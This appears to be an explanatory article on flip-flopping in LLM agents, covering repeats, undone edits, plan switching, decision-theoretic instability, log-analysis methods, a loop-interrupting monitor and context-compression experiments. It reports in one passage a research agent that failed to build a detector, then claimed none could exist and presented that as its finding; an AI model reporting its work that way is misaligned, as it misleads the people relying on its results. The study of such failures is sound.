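# Decision instability and action reversal in autonomous agents

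## What a reversal is and when it is a fault

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, so that it can act on a computer, see the result and act again until the task is done. Agents repair software, search for information and run experiments. Some undo their own work, issue the same command many times, or alternate between two plans. Users tend to call all of this flip-flopping. It costs money because every step uses paid model time, and a run that keeps repeating itself may produce nothing useful. The behaviour is easier to notice than to explain, partly because competent workers also reverse their decisions.

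Two kinds of research are relevant to explaining reversals: engineers have counted them in the logs of language-model agents, and philosophers have studied idealised choosers for whom another option looks better as soon as they lean towards one.

### The agent loop and what ends it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool (a tool call). If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output (the observation) to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

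Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents on the company's Claude models, gives an example of an agent fixing failing tests. On turn one, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. On turn two, it reads the source file and the test file. On turn three, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass, and on turn four it reports the fix. The agent had good reason to run the same test command twice, because the code had changed in between.

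The model keeps nothing between calls. Codex sends the history with every call, and the only information the agent has about its earlier steps is what the program puts in the prompt. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the program replaces the older part with a shorter summary. This is context compression, which OpenAI and Anthropic call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in the process. Files the agent has changed stay changed, even if the summary doesn't mention them.

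*AgentLoop* (2026) names three common ways for an agent to stop: a fixed budget, the end of a set workflow, and the model's own judgement that it has finished. The model's judgement alone gives little protection, so operators also cap the number of turns, the spending, the time, the retries, or the depth to which one process may call another. A cap can also stop a run too early. In the worked example, a maximum of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. Spending can slightly exceed its cap, because Anthropic's program compares the bill with the cap only after a response has arrived. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two checks to its sketch of the loop. One automatically tests whether the agent has reached the goal, and the other looks for progress over the last three steps and hands a stuck task to a human.

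Some developers leave out limits on how long an agent can loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) used an automatic analyser to check the source code of 6,549 agent projects. The analyser flagged 74 loops that seemed to have no effective limit, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In 26 of the 68, stopping depended on the model's output. One project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan inside a loop that continues until a parser can read the reply. It has no cap on attempts, so if the model keeps producing malformed plans, the program keeps calling it and the costs keep rising. The researchers read the code without watching it run, so they established only that these loops could run away. Fewer than 1% of the projects were affected, though the analyser misses some cases. The study also doesn't cover agents that have a proper limit but waste every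 turn within it.

A step limit alone stops a run without producing an answer. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) collected 217 questions on which agents had earlier returned no answer. With only a step limit, 32 of the 217 runs (14.7%) again ended without an answer, 29 of them because they had used up the budget. When the program also warned the model from 65% of the budget onwards, every run returned an answer and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%. The 14.7% does not estimate how often runs end without an answer in ordinary use, because the set contains only questions that had already caused trouble.

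### Four things that flip-flopping can mean

Repeating a step is the easiest pattern to recognise. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time. The paper counts a step as a repeat only when both the call and the observation match an earlier step. A repeat is not strictly a reversal, because it undoes nothing, but it appears in the same logs as reversals and can have the same cause.

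An agent undoes a step when it restores what was there before. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a run of SWE-agent, a software-repair program, with the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent edited a file at step 14, the tests failed at steps 15 and 16, and the agent restored the original at step 17. Two agents can also undo each other's work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) counts a "redo" when one agent removes at least three lines that another has added and the lines come back on the next turn.

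An agent can also alternate between whole plans, and no single step need look wrong. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow report. It starts to rewrite the database query, drops that to build a cache, then drops the cache to return to the query, and finishes neither. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a similar pattern as a common failure of research agents, which switch to a new direction after a few failed experiments without understanding why those failed. It also lists the opposite failure, in which an agent stays stuck in one class of methods.

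An agent can also switch answers while reasoning, before it acts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from training. Asked for the area of a triangle, the model derives 24, writes 48, corrects itself, and writes "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN" before settling on 48. The correct answer was 24, but the model had been rewarded for 48 because of a wrong label in the training data. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and did not see such distressed episodes in ordinary pilot use.

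Smaller flips are common and mostly invisible. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off the reasoning of several Qwen3 models after each sentence and forced an answer. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the forced answer changed and changed back within a few sentences (C to B to C, say) about three times per problem. When the task was to pick a tool from a list, the answer hardly changed. Agents spend much of their time picking tools, so the rate of three flips per problem probably does not apply to them, although picking one tool from a short list is easier than carrying out a long task.

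### When going back is right

The test for any reversal is whether the agent learned something that justified it. A failed test run, a new instruction or an error found in earlier reasoning can all count. So can the result of a deliberate trial, where the agent makes a change to see what happens and plans to undo it if it does not help.

Liu and colleagues classify restoring the file at step 17 as an inefficiency. By the criterion above it was the right move, because the agent removed the edit after two rounds of failing tests. The mistake, if there was one, was the edit itself. In another run from the same data, by contrast, the agent issued failing edit commands on one file 183 times, until it hit its cost limit, and it probably learned nothing from the later failures that it could not have learned from the first ten.

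Agents also fail by not turning back when they should, so a log with no reversals may show an agent that cannot abandon a bad idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two research agents whose automated reviews of their own work were repeatedly negative. Neither dropped its approach and started again, though both had the tools to do so. One failed to build a detector, then argued that no such detector could exist and reported that as its finding. The requirement to produce a paper may have contributed to this. *TraceML* (2026) compared agents with top human developers on machine-learning tasks. The humans returned to something like an earlier version of their work on 9% of the occasions when they could have, and 78% of those returns led to a better result than the earlier version. Codex made one such return across all its runs, and a second agent, MLEvolve, made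 none.

Switching back and forth between approaches can be optimal even when the only new information is that nothing has worked yet, though from outside it would look a lot like dithering. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an idealised worker who does not know how hard a problem is or whether any given approach is sound. Under the optimal policy, the worker puts all effort into a new approach for a while, then splits effort among all the approaches tried so far, then tries another new one. No test result or message arrives in between, but continued failure is itself evidence that the approaches tried so far are flawed.

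New information justifies a reversal only if it supports the change. In the transcripts behind *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, agents often mistook a colleague's edits for a botched attempt at their own task, when the edits served a separate requirement. Models can also abandon a correct answer after simple questioning that adds no new information. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) labels this "self-doubt" and counts 338 instances, about a quarter of the failures it classifies.

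The evidence linking repeats to failure is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B failed 85% of runs with a repeat and 68% of runs without one; for Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 48% and 12%. But *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which classifies failures in agents that carry out investigations, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Different definitions may explain some of this disagreement, since Chen and colleagues count a step as a repeat only if the observation is also identical. The gap they found also does not establish that repeats cause failure, because hard tasks lead to longer runs, which leave more room both to repeat a step and to fail. Even an exact repeat can make sense, as when an agent checks a slow job twice and learns each time that it is still running.

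### When the choice is itself evidence

Some decisions would produce reversals even in a chooser with perfect memory and steady judgement. To see how, one needs a little decision theory. A chooser has options, the things she can do. There are several states that the world may be in, which her choice cannot influence, and she gives each a probability. Every combination of an option and a state has a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The causal expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

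EU(option) = sum over states of P(state) × U(option, state)

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) uses a problem that goes back to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has a place written in his appointment book, and she dies only if she is there. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

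| Tereza's option | Appointment is in Damascus | Appointment is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Tereza thinks the two places equally likely, staying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and fleeing is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, so she should stay.

Death, however, reliably predicts where she will be, so her decision to stay is evidence that Damascus is written in his book, even though her decision can't change what is written there.

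Suppose that leaning towards Damascus raises Tereza's probability for Death in Damascus to 0.99. Staying is now worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, so she leans towards Aleppo. If that makes her 99% sure of Death in Aleppo, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9, so she leans towards Damascus again. An option is ratifiable, roughly, if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once the chooser supposes that she has chosen it. Neither of Tereza's options is ratifiable, and she is in a state of decision instability, in which leaning towards any option makes another look better.

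Tereza's case is a problem for the test of a justified reversal. She passes the test every time, because before each change of mind she has learned something relevant, namely which way she is leaning, yet the changes lead nowhere. Judging reversals in a decision like hers requires examining the decision itself as well as the evidence. But Tereza is an idealised chooser with exact probabilities, and a language-model agent that goes back and forth is not necessarily in her position. An agent that had forgotten what it tried an hour ago could produce a similar log.

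### Three senses of regret

Tereza will regret whichever city she picks, meaning she will wish she had chosen otherwise. Expecting this before she acts is called anticipated regret.

Economists also use the word for a penalty that they include in a person's preferences. She values an outcome less when another option would have done better. A prize of 9 is worth less than 9 to her if she passed up 12, and she may accept a smaller prize on average to avoid that comparison.

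In learning theory, regret is the total that the best fixed option would have earned over many rounds, minus the total that the learning algorithm earned. It doesn't depend on the algorithm predicting the shortfall or having a preference against it. This measure evaluates a method over many rounds and gives no reason for or against a single choice, so only regret as a wish to have chosen otherwise and regret as a penalty built into preferences matter here.

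### The order of diagnosis

To diagnose reversals, an investigator first finds and counts them in the agent's log, noting what the agent had learned between each step and its reversal. The next possible cause to check is memory, because an agent that has lost the record of a step may repeat or undo it for that reason alone, and this is easy to test by restoring the record. If the agent still reverses itself with the full history available, the investigator examines the model's judgement by giving it the same choice several times under identical conditions and checking whether it chooses the same way.

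Checking whether any option is ratifiable is worthwhile only after that. If none is, the next questions are whether a random draw or more training would settle the agent's choice, and how the agent should choose when it will regret every option. Circular preferences, and plans that the agent rejects at later steps, can also leave a decision without a stable answer, and each needs its own check. Limits on reconsideration come last, because an operator who sets them before knowing why the agent reverses may well block the reversals that were right.

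## Finding and counting reversals in an agent's log

An investigator who suspects an agent of reversing its decisions starts with its trajectory, the full record of its actions and observations on one task. A person can read a dozen steps in full, but with a hundred steps, or a thousand runs, a program has to pick out possible reversals for a person to judge.

### The procedure

The program first computes a hash of the state of the work after every step. A hash is a short string computed from the state. Identical states always have the same hash, and different states practically never do. For a coding agent, the state is every file that the agent can change, and version-control software such as Git already computes hashes of this kind. The investigator has to leave out anything that changes by itself, such as caches and log files, because a single changing timestamp would make every state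 look new.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything the task depends on. A fingerprint of the source files alone could miss an agent installing a package, removing it and installing it again. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of every package as the state in a puzzle about conflicting software packages. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from their logs, treats two text states as the same only if they match exactly. For agents that work on a screen, it uses an image model to turn each screenshot into a list of numbers, and treats two screens as the same state if the similarity between their lists is at least 0.999.

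Next, the program marks returns. A return is a step after which the fingerprint equals an earlier one, with at least one different fingerprint in between.

Fingerprints of the whole state can miss partial undoing. If an agent edits one file, then another, and restores only the first, the resulting state matches no earlier one. So the program also compares edits with one another and marks any edit that removes lines an earlier edit added or puts back lines an earlier edit removed.

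For each marked step, the investigator lists what the agent observed between the original step and its reversal. The investigator must then judge whether any of it was new and whether it supported going back, because fingerprints can't show this.

### A worked log

In this constructed log, an agent tries to make a failing test pass by editing one file. The file starts in state A, and e1 and e2 are different error messages.

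| Step | Action | File afterwards | Test result | Exact repeat | Return to earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run test | A | e1 | | |
| 2 | Edit | B | | | |
| 3 | Run test | B | e2 | | |
| 4 | Edit | A | | | yes |
| 5 | Run test | A | e1 | of step 1 | |
| 6 | Edit | B | | of step 2 | yes |
| 7 | Run test | B | e2 | of step 3 | |
| 8 | Edit | C | | | |
| 9 | Run test | C | passes | | |

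The exact-repeat rule from *DeLoop* flags a step when both its call and its observation match those of an earlier step. If the editor confirms every edit with the same message, the rule flags steps 5, 6 and 7. It misses step 4, the first reversal, because the agent had never issued that edit before. The state-revisit rule flags the edits at steps 4 and 6 and ignores the test runs, which change nothing.

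Edits 4 and 6 together make an oscillation, but only edit 6 is a reversal without new evidence, so it is the one to investigate. Before edit 4, the agent had seen e2, which was new. Restoring A was right if e2 meant that B had broken something, but it undid progress if B had fixed e1 and let the test run on to a later fault. Between edits 4 and 6, the agent saw only e1, which it had known about since step 1.

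Steps 5 and 7 are hardly faults, since the file had just changed. The waste was in the preceding edit. Step 5 might even have been useful if the test sometimes fails at random.

Both rules also fail in other ways. Test output often includes the running time, so an exact comparison fails unless the program strips it out first. The state-revisit rule wrongly flags ordinary debugging, in which the agent adds a line to print a value, runs the code and removes the line. It also misses a return to B if the agent words one comment differently the second time. Neither rule catches an agent that alternates between whole plans, such as the database query and the cache, if it leaves its half-finished code in place. To find these switches, the investigator has to read the agent's stated plans or label each step with the part of the task it serves.

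### Four thousand repair runs

Liu and colleagues automated much of this kind of search for agents that repair software. They ran two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on 500 real software faults, producing 4,000 trajectories. Their program turns each trajectory into a graph in which every distinct action, meaning a command with its arguments, is a point, and arrows join the actions in the order the agent took them. When the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to an existing point. A second set of arrows links folders to files and files to blocks of code, which shows whether the agent searched the project steadily or wandered.

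The program then condenses each graph into a string of phases: L for locating the fault, P for patching the code and V for validating the patch. The phase depends on context as well as on the command, so a test run counts as L before the first patch and as V after it. One SWE-agent run becomes L₅P₅LPV, which stands for five search steps, five edits, another search step, another edit and a check.

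A move from P back to L, or from V back to P or L, is a backtrack. To explain a backtrack, the program checks whether the last action before it failed. If it did, the researchers attribute the backtrack to poor reasoning or poor tool use, though backtracking may still have been the right response. If the action succeeded, they treat the backtrack as normal work.

In this notation, the worked log is written LPVPVPVPV. An agent that tried four different fixes, each based on the last failure, would produce the same string. Phase strings are therefore better for comparing the course of many runs than for finding reversals in a single run.

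Runs that fixed the fault almost always ended in V, while failed runs often ended in L or P. For SWE-agent with the small model Devstral, the most common pattern on easy faults it fixed was L₂PV. On hard faults it failed to fix, it was L₃ followed by four rounds of PV. Failed runs were generally longer and had more loops, though for Claude Sonnet 4, length and loop count mostly did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Harder faults also produced longer and more complex runs, so difficulty may explain part of this difference.

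To find wasteful behaviour, the researchers read a 15% sample of the graphs, described nine patterns and had a program search for them in all 4,000. Two of the patterns bear directly on reversals:

- **EditReversion** is the undoing of an earlier successful edit. "Successful" means only that the editor accepted the change, so the pattern includes justified reversals.
- **UnresolvedRetry** is a series of failed edits to one file with no later success. The run with 183 failed edit commands is the extreme case.

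The patching patterns were more common in failed runs than in successful ones, especially EditReversion and edits that failed because the text to be replaced was not in the file. The search also flagged some behaviour in the validation phase, but the researchers read those cases and judged none of them wasteful. That supports the lenient verdict on steps 5 and 7 of the worked log.

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often than the weaker models but also showed more waste. The extra waste was in its searches, where it reopened files, viewed overlapping ranges of lines, or read files it did not go on to edit. The weaker models had more failed edits. After reading the runs, the researchers suggest that Claude reasons at length before committing to a solution, which helps on hard faults but adds steps on others.

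The counting method probably adds to the effect. The study reports the share of runs with at least one pattern, which penalizes longer runs. It also counts reading a neighbouring file as waste if the agent doesn't then edit that file, even if the agent learned something from it. A raw count of inefficiencies can therefore rank a better agent below a worse one.

### A monitor that interrupts loops

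Liu and colleagues also built a version that draws the graph while the agent works. After each step, this monitor checks SWE-agent's run for three problems: departing from the prescribed plan, such as by submitting a patch without testing it; repeating a cycle of actions; and staying in one phase for a long time, such as searching for five steps without making an edit.

When the monitor detects a plan violation or a cycle, it rolls the run back by deleting the latest step from the record and sending the agent a message in its place. After a cycle, this message is a request to summarise what keeps failing and choose one decisive next step. When the agent stays in one phase for a long time, the monitor keeps the latest step and only adds advice, because it is unclear which step was at fault. The checks take less than 10 milliseconds. An operator who copies this design should restore the files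 along with the record, or the agent may find changes it has no record of making.

To test the monitor, the researchers started with 153 cases in which a run had gone wrong. They ran the ordinary agent three more times on each and kept the 86 in which the problem recurred at least twice.

| Model | Cases | Fixed without monitor | Fixed with monitor | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
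| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The agent fixed about 19 faults with the monitor, up from 9 without it. These are few cases to base a conclusion on, and the comparison favours the monitor. Without the monitor, a fault counted as fixed only if the agent fixed it in every repeated run that showed the trouble. The paper mentions no such requirement for the monitored agent, and fixing a fault once is easier than fixing it two or three times.

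The share of runs with oscillation fell from 100% to between 0% and 9%. Some of that fall follows from the study's design, because the researchers had picked runs that oscillated and the monitor deletes the step that completes a cycle. The drop in run length is better evidence that the monitor helps, especially for Devstral, which had been using about 100 steps per case.

The test does not show how the monitor would affect healthy runs. In the worked log, the graph already contains a loop at step 3, when the agent reruns the test command on new code. A monitor that reacted to every such loop would interrupt good work, so its usefulness depends heavily on how it detects progress. The test also left out OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose many repeated views seemed to do little harm.

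### Loops in games and on screens

*TIDE* measures something narrower than a return to an earlier state. A cycle is a stretch of the run that begins and ends in the same state and has no smaller cycle inside it. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. A loop is a cycle that the agent repeats immediately, with the same actions and states, and the loop ratio is the share of all actions that go into such repeats:

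loop ratio = actions in immediately repeated cycles ÷ all actions

The loop ratio doesn't count the first trip around a cycle, because the agent may have learned from it. The worked log has a loop ratio of zero because the agent never completes the same round trip twice in a row.

In a coding agent's log, a test run leaves the file unchanged, so it forms a small cycle of its own, and any round trip that contains a test run is not counted. Removing steps that change nothing before looking for round trips prevents this.

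The published pseudocode also misses repeated cycles that the formula counts, because it compares each cycle only with the last one that closed. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, the cycle from A back to A closes for the second time just after a cycle from B back to B, so the pseudocode finds no match. It should compare each new cycle with the one that ended where the new one begins. If the researchers' own program has the same flaw, their ratios mainly reflect actions that changed nothing.

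The study covered 17 models in five text environments. In FrozenLake, a game of walking across a grid without falling into holes, Qwen3-4B-Instruct spent 32.0% of its actions in loops. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent at most 0.2% in any of the five environments. The paper concludes that larger models in the same family loop less, and most of its comparisons support this. But in FrozenLake, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct spent 37.7% of its actions in loops, more than the 4B model.

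*TIDE* measures improvement by plotting the share of tasks solved by each step and taking the area under the curve, so an early success counts for more than a late one. In FrozenLake, tasks with a high loop ratio had low scores for the four models plotted, but a low ratio did not guarantee a high score. Part of the link is mechanical, because an agent that succeeds early stops and so has fewer chances to loop.

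An agent with a higher loop ratio can still have a higher improvement score than another agent. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, an agent that combined GPT-4o with a second model for locating buttons had a loop ratio of 36.8% and an improvement score of 15.8 out of 100, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% and a score of 8.4. The ratio is more useful for finding problems in one agent's runs than for ranking agents.

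A looping agent isn't necessarily undecided. During loops, the models' probabilities were more concentrated on a single action than at other times, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence. For most of the desktop agents, about half of the looped actions were clicks, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents had trouble hitting the right spot on the screen. An agent that keeps missing the button it has chosen needs to click more accurately, and help with deciding won't fix that.

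Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview by hand. The runs came from games whose rules the agent had to discover, such as a set of lights that respond only under hidden conditions. In 13 runs (28%), the agent kept issuing invalid actions after the game's responses showed that they had failed. Too little exploration appeared in 38 runs, trouble with memory in 27, and an inability to plan in only 2. A single run could have several faults. The prompts included the agent's past actions and the game's responses but not the agent's past reasoning, so the agent may have repeated some actions because it could no longer see why it had chosen them.

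Some repetition matches neither rule from the worked log. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V3 had to work out how an invented organism inherits its traits. For dozens of steps it kept crossing a blue specimen with a white one, writing a nearly identical note and looking up the offspring. Each cross used new specimens with new numbers and added more to the collection, so no call matched an earlier one and no earlier state recurred. A reader has to understand the task to see that the agent was repeating essentially the same experiment.

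Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the runs and mark eight types of failure, including "repetitive looping", with instructions to answer no when in doubt. This scales better than reading by hand, but the labels include the judge's errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the five models tested. For GLM-4.5, another of the five, next-word probabilities grew more concentrated as a run went on. The researchers call this "in-context locking", in which the agent settles into its early assumptions and habits.

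Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, broke up an agent's repetition by giving it false information. The task was to solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, each of which moves only when the others are in the right positions. OpenAI's o1 operated a real box through a robot arm, and GPT-4o operated a simulated one. In the simulation, the researchers randomly reversed the reported outcomes of some actions. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when all reports were true and almost three times as many when 40% were reversed. Its success rate declined when more than 40% were reversed.

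Conditions with more action loops tended to have less success (a correlation of −0.69), and loops were rarest at the 40% noise level. Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports interrupted the agent's fixed sequences without improving its reasoning. Each noise level had only 30 trials, and a loop is loosely defined as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice in a trial. An agent choosing among four parts at random for 20 moves would produce such a repeat more than half the time. Unsolved trials also run longer, which gives repeats more chances to occur.

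### Why the rates cannot be compared

Five definitions give five different counts for the nine-step worked log. Liu and colleagues' graph contains five repeated actions because it matches commands regardless of their results. The exact-repeat rule counts three steps, and the state-revisit rule counts two. The agent made one reversal without new evidence, and *TIDE*'s loop ratio is zero.

The denominator matters as much. Two returns are 22% of the steps in that log but 50% of the edits, and 100% of runs contain at least one. The studies differ on both counts:

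| Source | What counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any of several wasteful patterns | Runs, split by success |
| *TIDE* | Cycles repeated immediately | Actions |
| Xu and colleagues | Invalid actions repeated despite feedback | Failed runs of one model |
| Luo and colleagues | Looping as a judge model sees it | Labelled failures |
| Zenkri and Brock | Any recurring sequence of three or more actions | Trials |

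An agent's tools also affect the rates. SWE-agent and OpenHands edit a file by naming the exact text to replace, and an edit fails if that text is missing or occurs twice. Many of the failed edits that Liu and colleagues counted come from this design, and a different editor might prevent them without any change to the model. Rates also vary with the setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loop ratio was 1.4% on OSWorld and 21.6% on a comparable set of Windows tasks.

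All five studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so their reversal rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but their methods are less outdated. To judge whether an agent reverses itself too often, an investigator should compare it with an earlier version on the same tasks and with the same tools. Before counting, the investigator should define what counts as a reversal and choose the denominator for the rate.

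## Testing whether lost memory explains the reversals

Once an investigator finds reversals that no new evidence supports, the next step is to check whether the agent still had a record of what it was reversing. In a long run, context compression may have removed that record. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a real session with a coding agent in which a decision disappeared when the program compressed the history, and the agent behaved differently afterwards.

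### How to run the test

The test varies only whether the prompt includes the record of one earlier step. The investigator restores the files to their state just before the reversal and prepares two versions of the prompt, one with the earlier step and its result and one without them. The model then chooses its next action many times from each version, because its choice may vary even when the prompt is identical. If it reverses itself far more often without the record, the missing record explains the reversal. If it does so about equally often with and without the record, the cause is something else.

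In the worked log, the agent's edit at step 6 restored a version that had already failed at step 3. Suppose a summary had removed steps 2 and 3 from the prompt by then. If the agent made the same edit in 12 of 20 samples without those steps and in 1 of 20 with them, the investigator could attribute the reversal to the summary.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) restores the files by rerunning the agent's original tool calls in order, without showing the agent the calls or their outputs. It uses only tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its earlier runs, so a later failure is unlikely to be bad luck. It also separates progress that exists only in the prompt, such as a list of candidates already ruled out, from progress saved in files. An agent that loses progress held only in the prompt has to redo the work, while one that loses its record of saved progress may find edits it does not recognise.

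Deleting a step changes more than what the agent knows. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) removed the exchange in which an agent had written out its plan and kept the later steps. This shortened the prompt, moved the remaining text to new positions, and left a gap in the conversation. An investigator can fill the gap with neutral text of the same length. Some later messages also restated the plan, so the deletion removed only part of it. Any edits to those messages have to be the same in the versions with and without the original exchange, or they add a second difference.

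### What happens when the record goes

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on CodeGym, a set of coding puzzles that an agent solves by calling tools. Their exact-repeat rule ignores differences in spacing and argument order, and they count a run as looping if it contains at least one repeat.

The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the program summarised the history every time it passed 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Most working agents have far higher limits and summarise much less often.

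To test whether missing records caused the increase, the researchers rebuilt 300 prompts from moments after a compression. One version of each prompt kept the latest completed call and its result, and the other left them out. Over eight samples per version, the agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. The researchers had deliberately balanced the sample between runs that looped and runs that did not. After they weighted the two groups by how common they are, the difference was still 44.3 percentage points.

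That experiment tests a call the agent had just made. A second experiment used 150 points where the agent had repeated a call, often much later. The agent repeated the call in 16.5% of samples when its full history was restored, and in 53.3% when only the record of that call was left out. The exact wording of the record mattered little. In a related test, the agent repeated itself about as often with a one-line note of the action and its result (17.6%) as with the original text (15.3%).

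The agent also made some use of the record's contents. At 80 other points, an earlier call had returned a different result each time, so trying again was reasonable. With the record present, the agent tried again in 51.7% of samples.

The effect of compression varies between models. Across all 300 test tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and 34.3% with summaries. The paper's headline figure of a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini compares only the runs long enough to need a summary with all the full-history runs, so it also reflects the tendency of longer runs to loop more. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries, so lost records do not explain its looping.

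### Repeats with the record in view

Lost memory is only part of the cause, even for Qwen3-8B. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its prompt. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that had already been summarized. Since 29.0% of full-history runs also contained a repeat, compression seems to have added a second cause of repeats to an existing one. Restoring the summarized calls would remove roughly half of this model's looping runs.

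Compression can also cause agents to repeat steps without losing the facts. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents in DataClaw, a program that rewrites the agent's working memory at every step. For most models, the rewritten memory kept 92–100% of the computed values. Yet among models prone to answering too early, 81% of repeats re-checked a value that was still in memory. With GPT-5.5, 42% of runs reached 100 or more calls, at eight times the cost, and no run did so without the rewriting. The paper's explanation is that the model treats its result as unreliable and keeps checking it. Perhaps the memory kept the value but lost the working that supported it. Testing this would require restoring the working along with the value.

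The evidence is also much stronger for repeats than for switching back and forth. Chen and colleagues counted cases in which an agent called a tool with one argument, then another, then the first again. Such alternations made up 0.4% of actions with the full history and 0.3% under compression, while exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8%. The alternation count would miss an agent switching between whole plans. Still, an investigator who finds an agent switching back and forth in a compressed run should not assume that compression caused it.

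### Whether a better summary is enough

If a poor summary causes the looping, a better one should reduce it. Chen and colleagues tested summaries that either listed every executed call or kept a ledger of actions already tried. Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, compared with 57.3% with the ordinary summary.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) got better results by judging summaries on what the agent did next. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can look up a forgotten fact again. The researchers returned the agents to 590 points where a summary had replaced recent history, and let them continue for up to five actions with either the summary or the original text. On its first action, an agent with the summary made an average of 0.108 more failed calls than one with the original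 text, or about one extra failure in every nine continuations. It also repeated more calls, especially from the second action on.

The researchers then generated several summaries at the same point and compared the one that led to the fewest failed or repeated calls with the one that led to the most. A model used 12 such pairs to rewrite the instructions for summarising. MiniMax-M3 completed 77.1% of tasks with the new instructions, compared with 71.4% with the standard instructions and 85.7% with no compression. Kimi-K2.7-Code improved from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% without compression.

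The two studies do not directly conflict, because they used different models and tasks, and one mainly reports repeats while the other mainly reports completed tasks. But they suggest that adding a list of past actions is a poor test of whether better summaries would help. To test that, the operator has to try summaries and see how the agent behaves after each one.

Restoring one important item may not be enough either. In a separate test by Mehta and Datta, Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of runs in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with its full history. It completed 22.0% when the program kept only the instructions and the last four messages, and 20.7% when the program also kept the plan. Keeping the plan did not bring back the agent's earlier actions and observations. The researchers no longer have the task-by-task results, so the small differences can't be checked, but the large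 drop is hard to attribute to chance. An investigator should therefore restore the whole history first and then remove parts of it to find out which ones matter.

A run may contain many summaries, and most do little damage. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 197 summaries separately, with nine continuations from each summary and nine from the text it replaced. Of these, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Of the 67 summaries in failed runs, 43 left the chance of success unchanged, while 27 of the 130 in successful runs reduced it. A summary shortly before a reversal is therefore only a possible cause and needs to be tested. One successful rerun does not rule it out, since compression lowered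 the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs much faster than the share they solved at least once.

### Training an agent on its own repeats

Because Qwen3-8B often repeated calls that it could still see, Chen and colleagues changed the model instead of the summary. Their training method, DeLoop, takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. The agent works through training tasks under compression, and a program flags every repeat.
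2. The repeated action becomes the bad example, paired with the prompt the agent had just before it.
3. The program looks ahead in the same run for the first action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. That becomes the good example. If there isn't one, the program discards the repeat.
4. Training makes the good action more likely than the bad one, given the same prompt.

In the server-counting run, the repeated search is the bad example, and the agent's later call marking the server as visited is the good one. Nobody has to label the right answer, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed.

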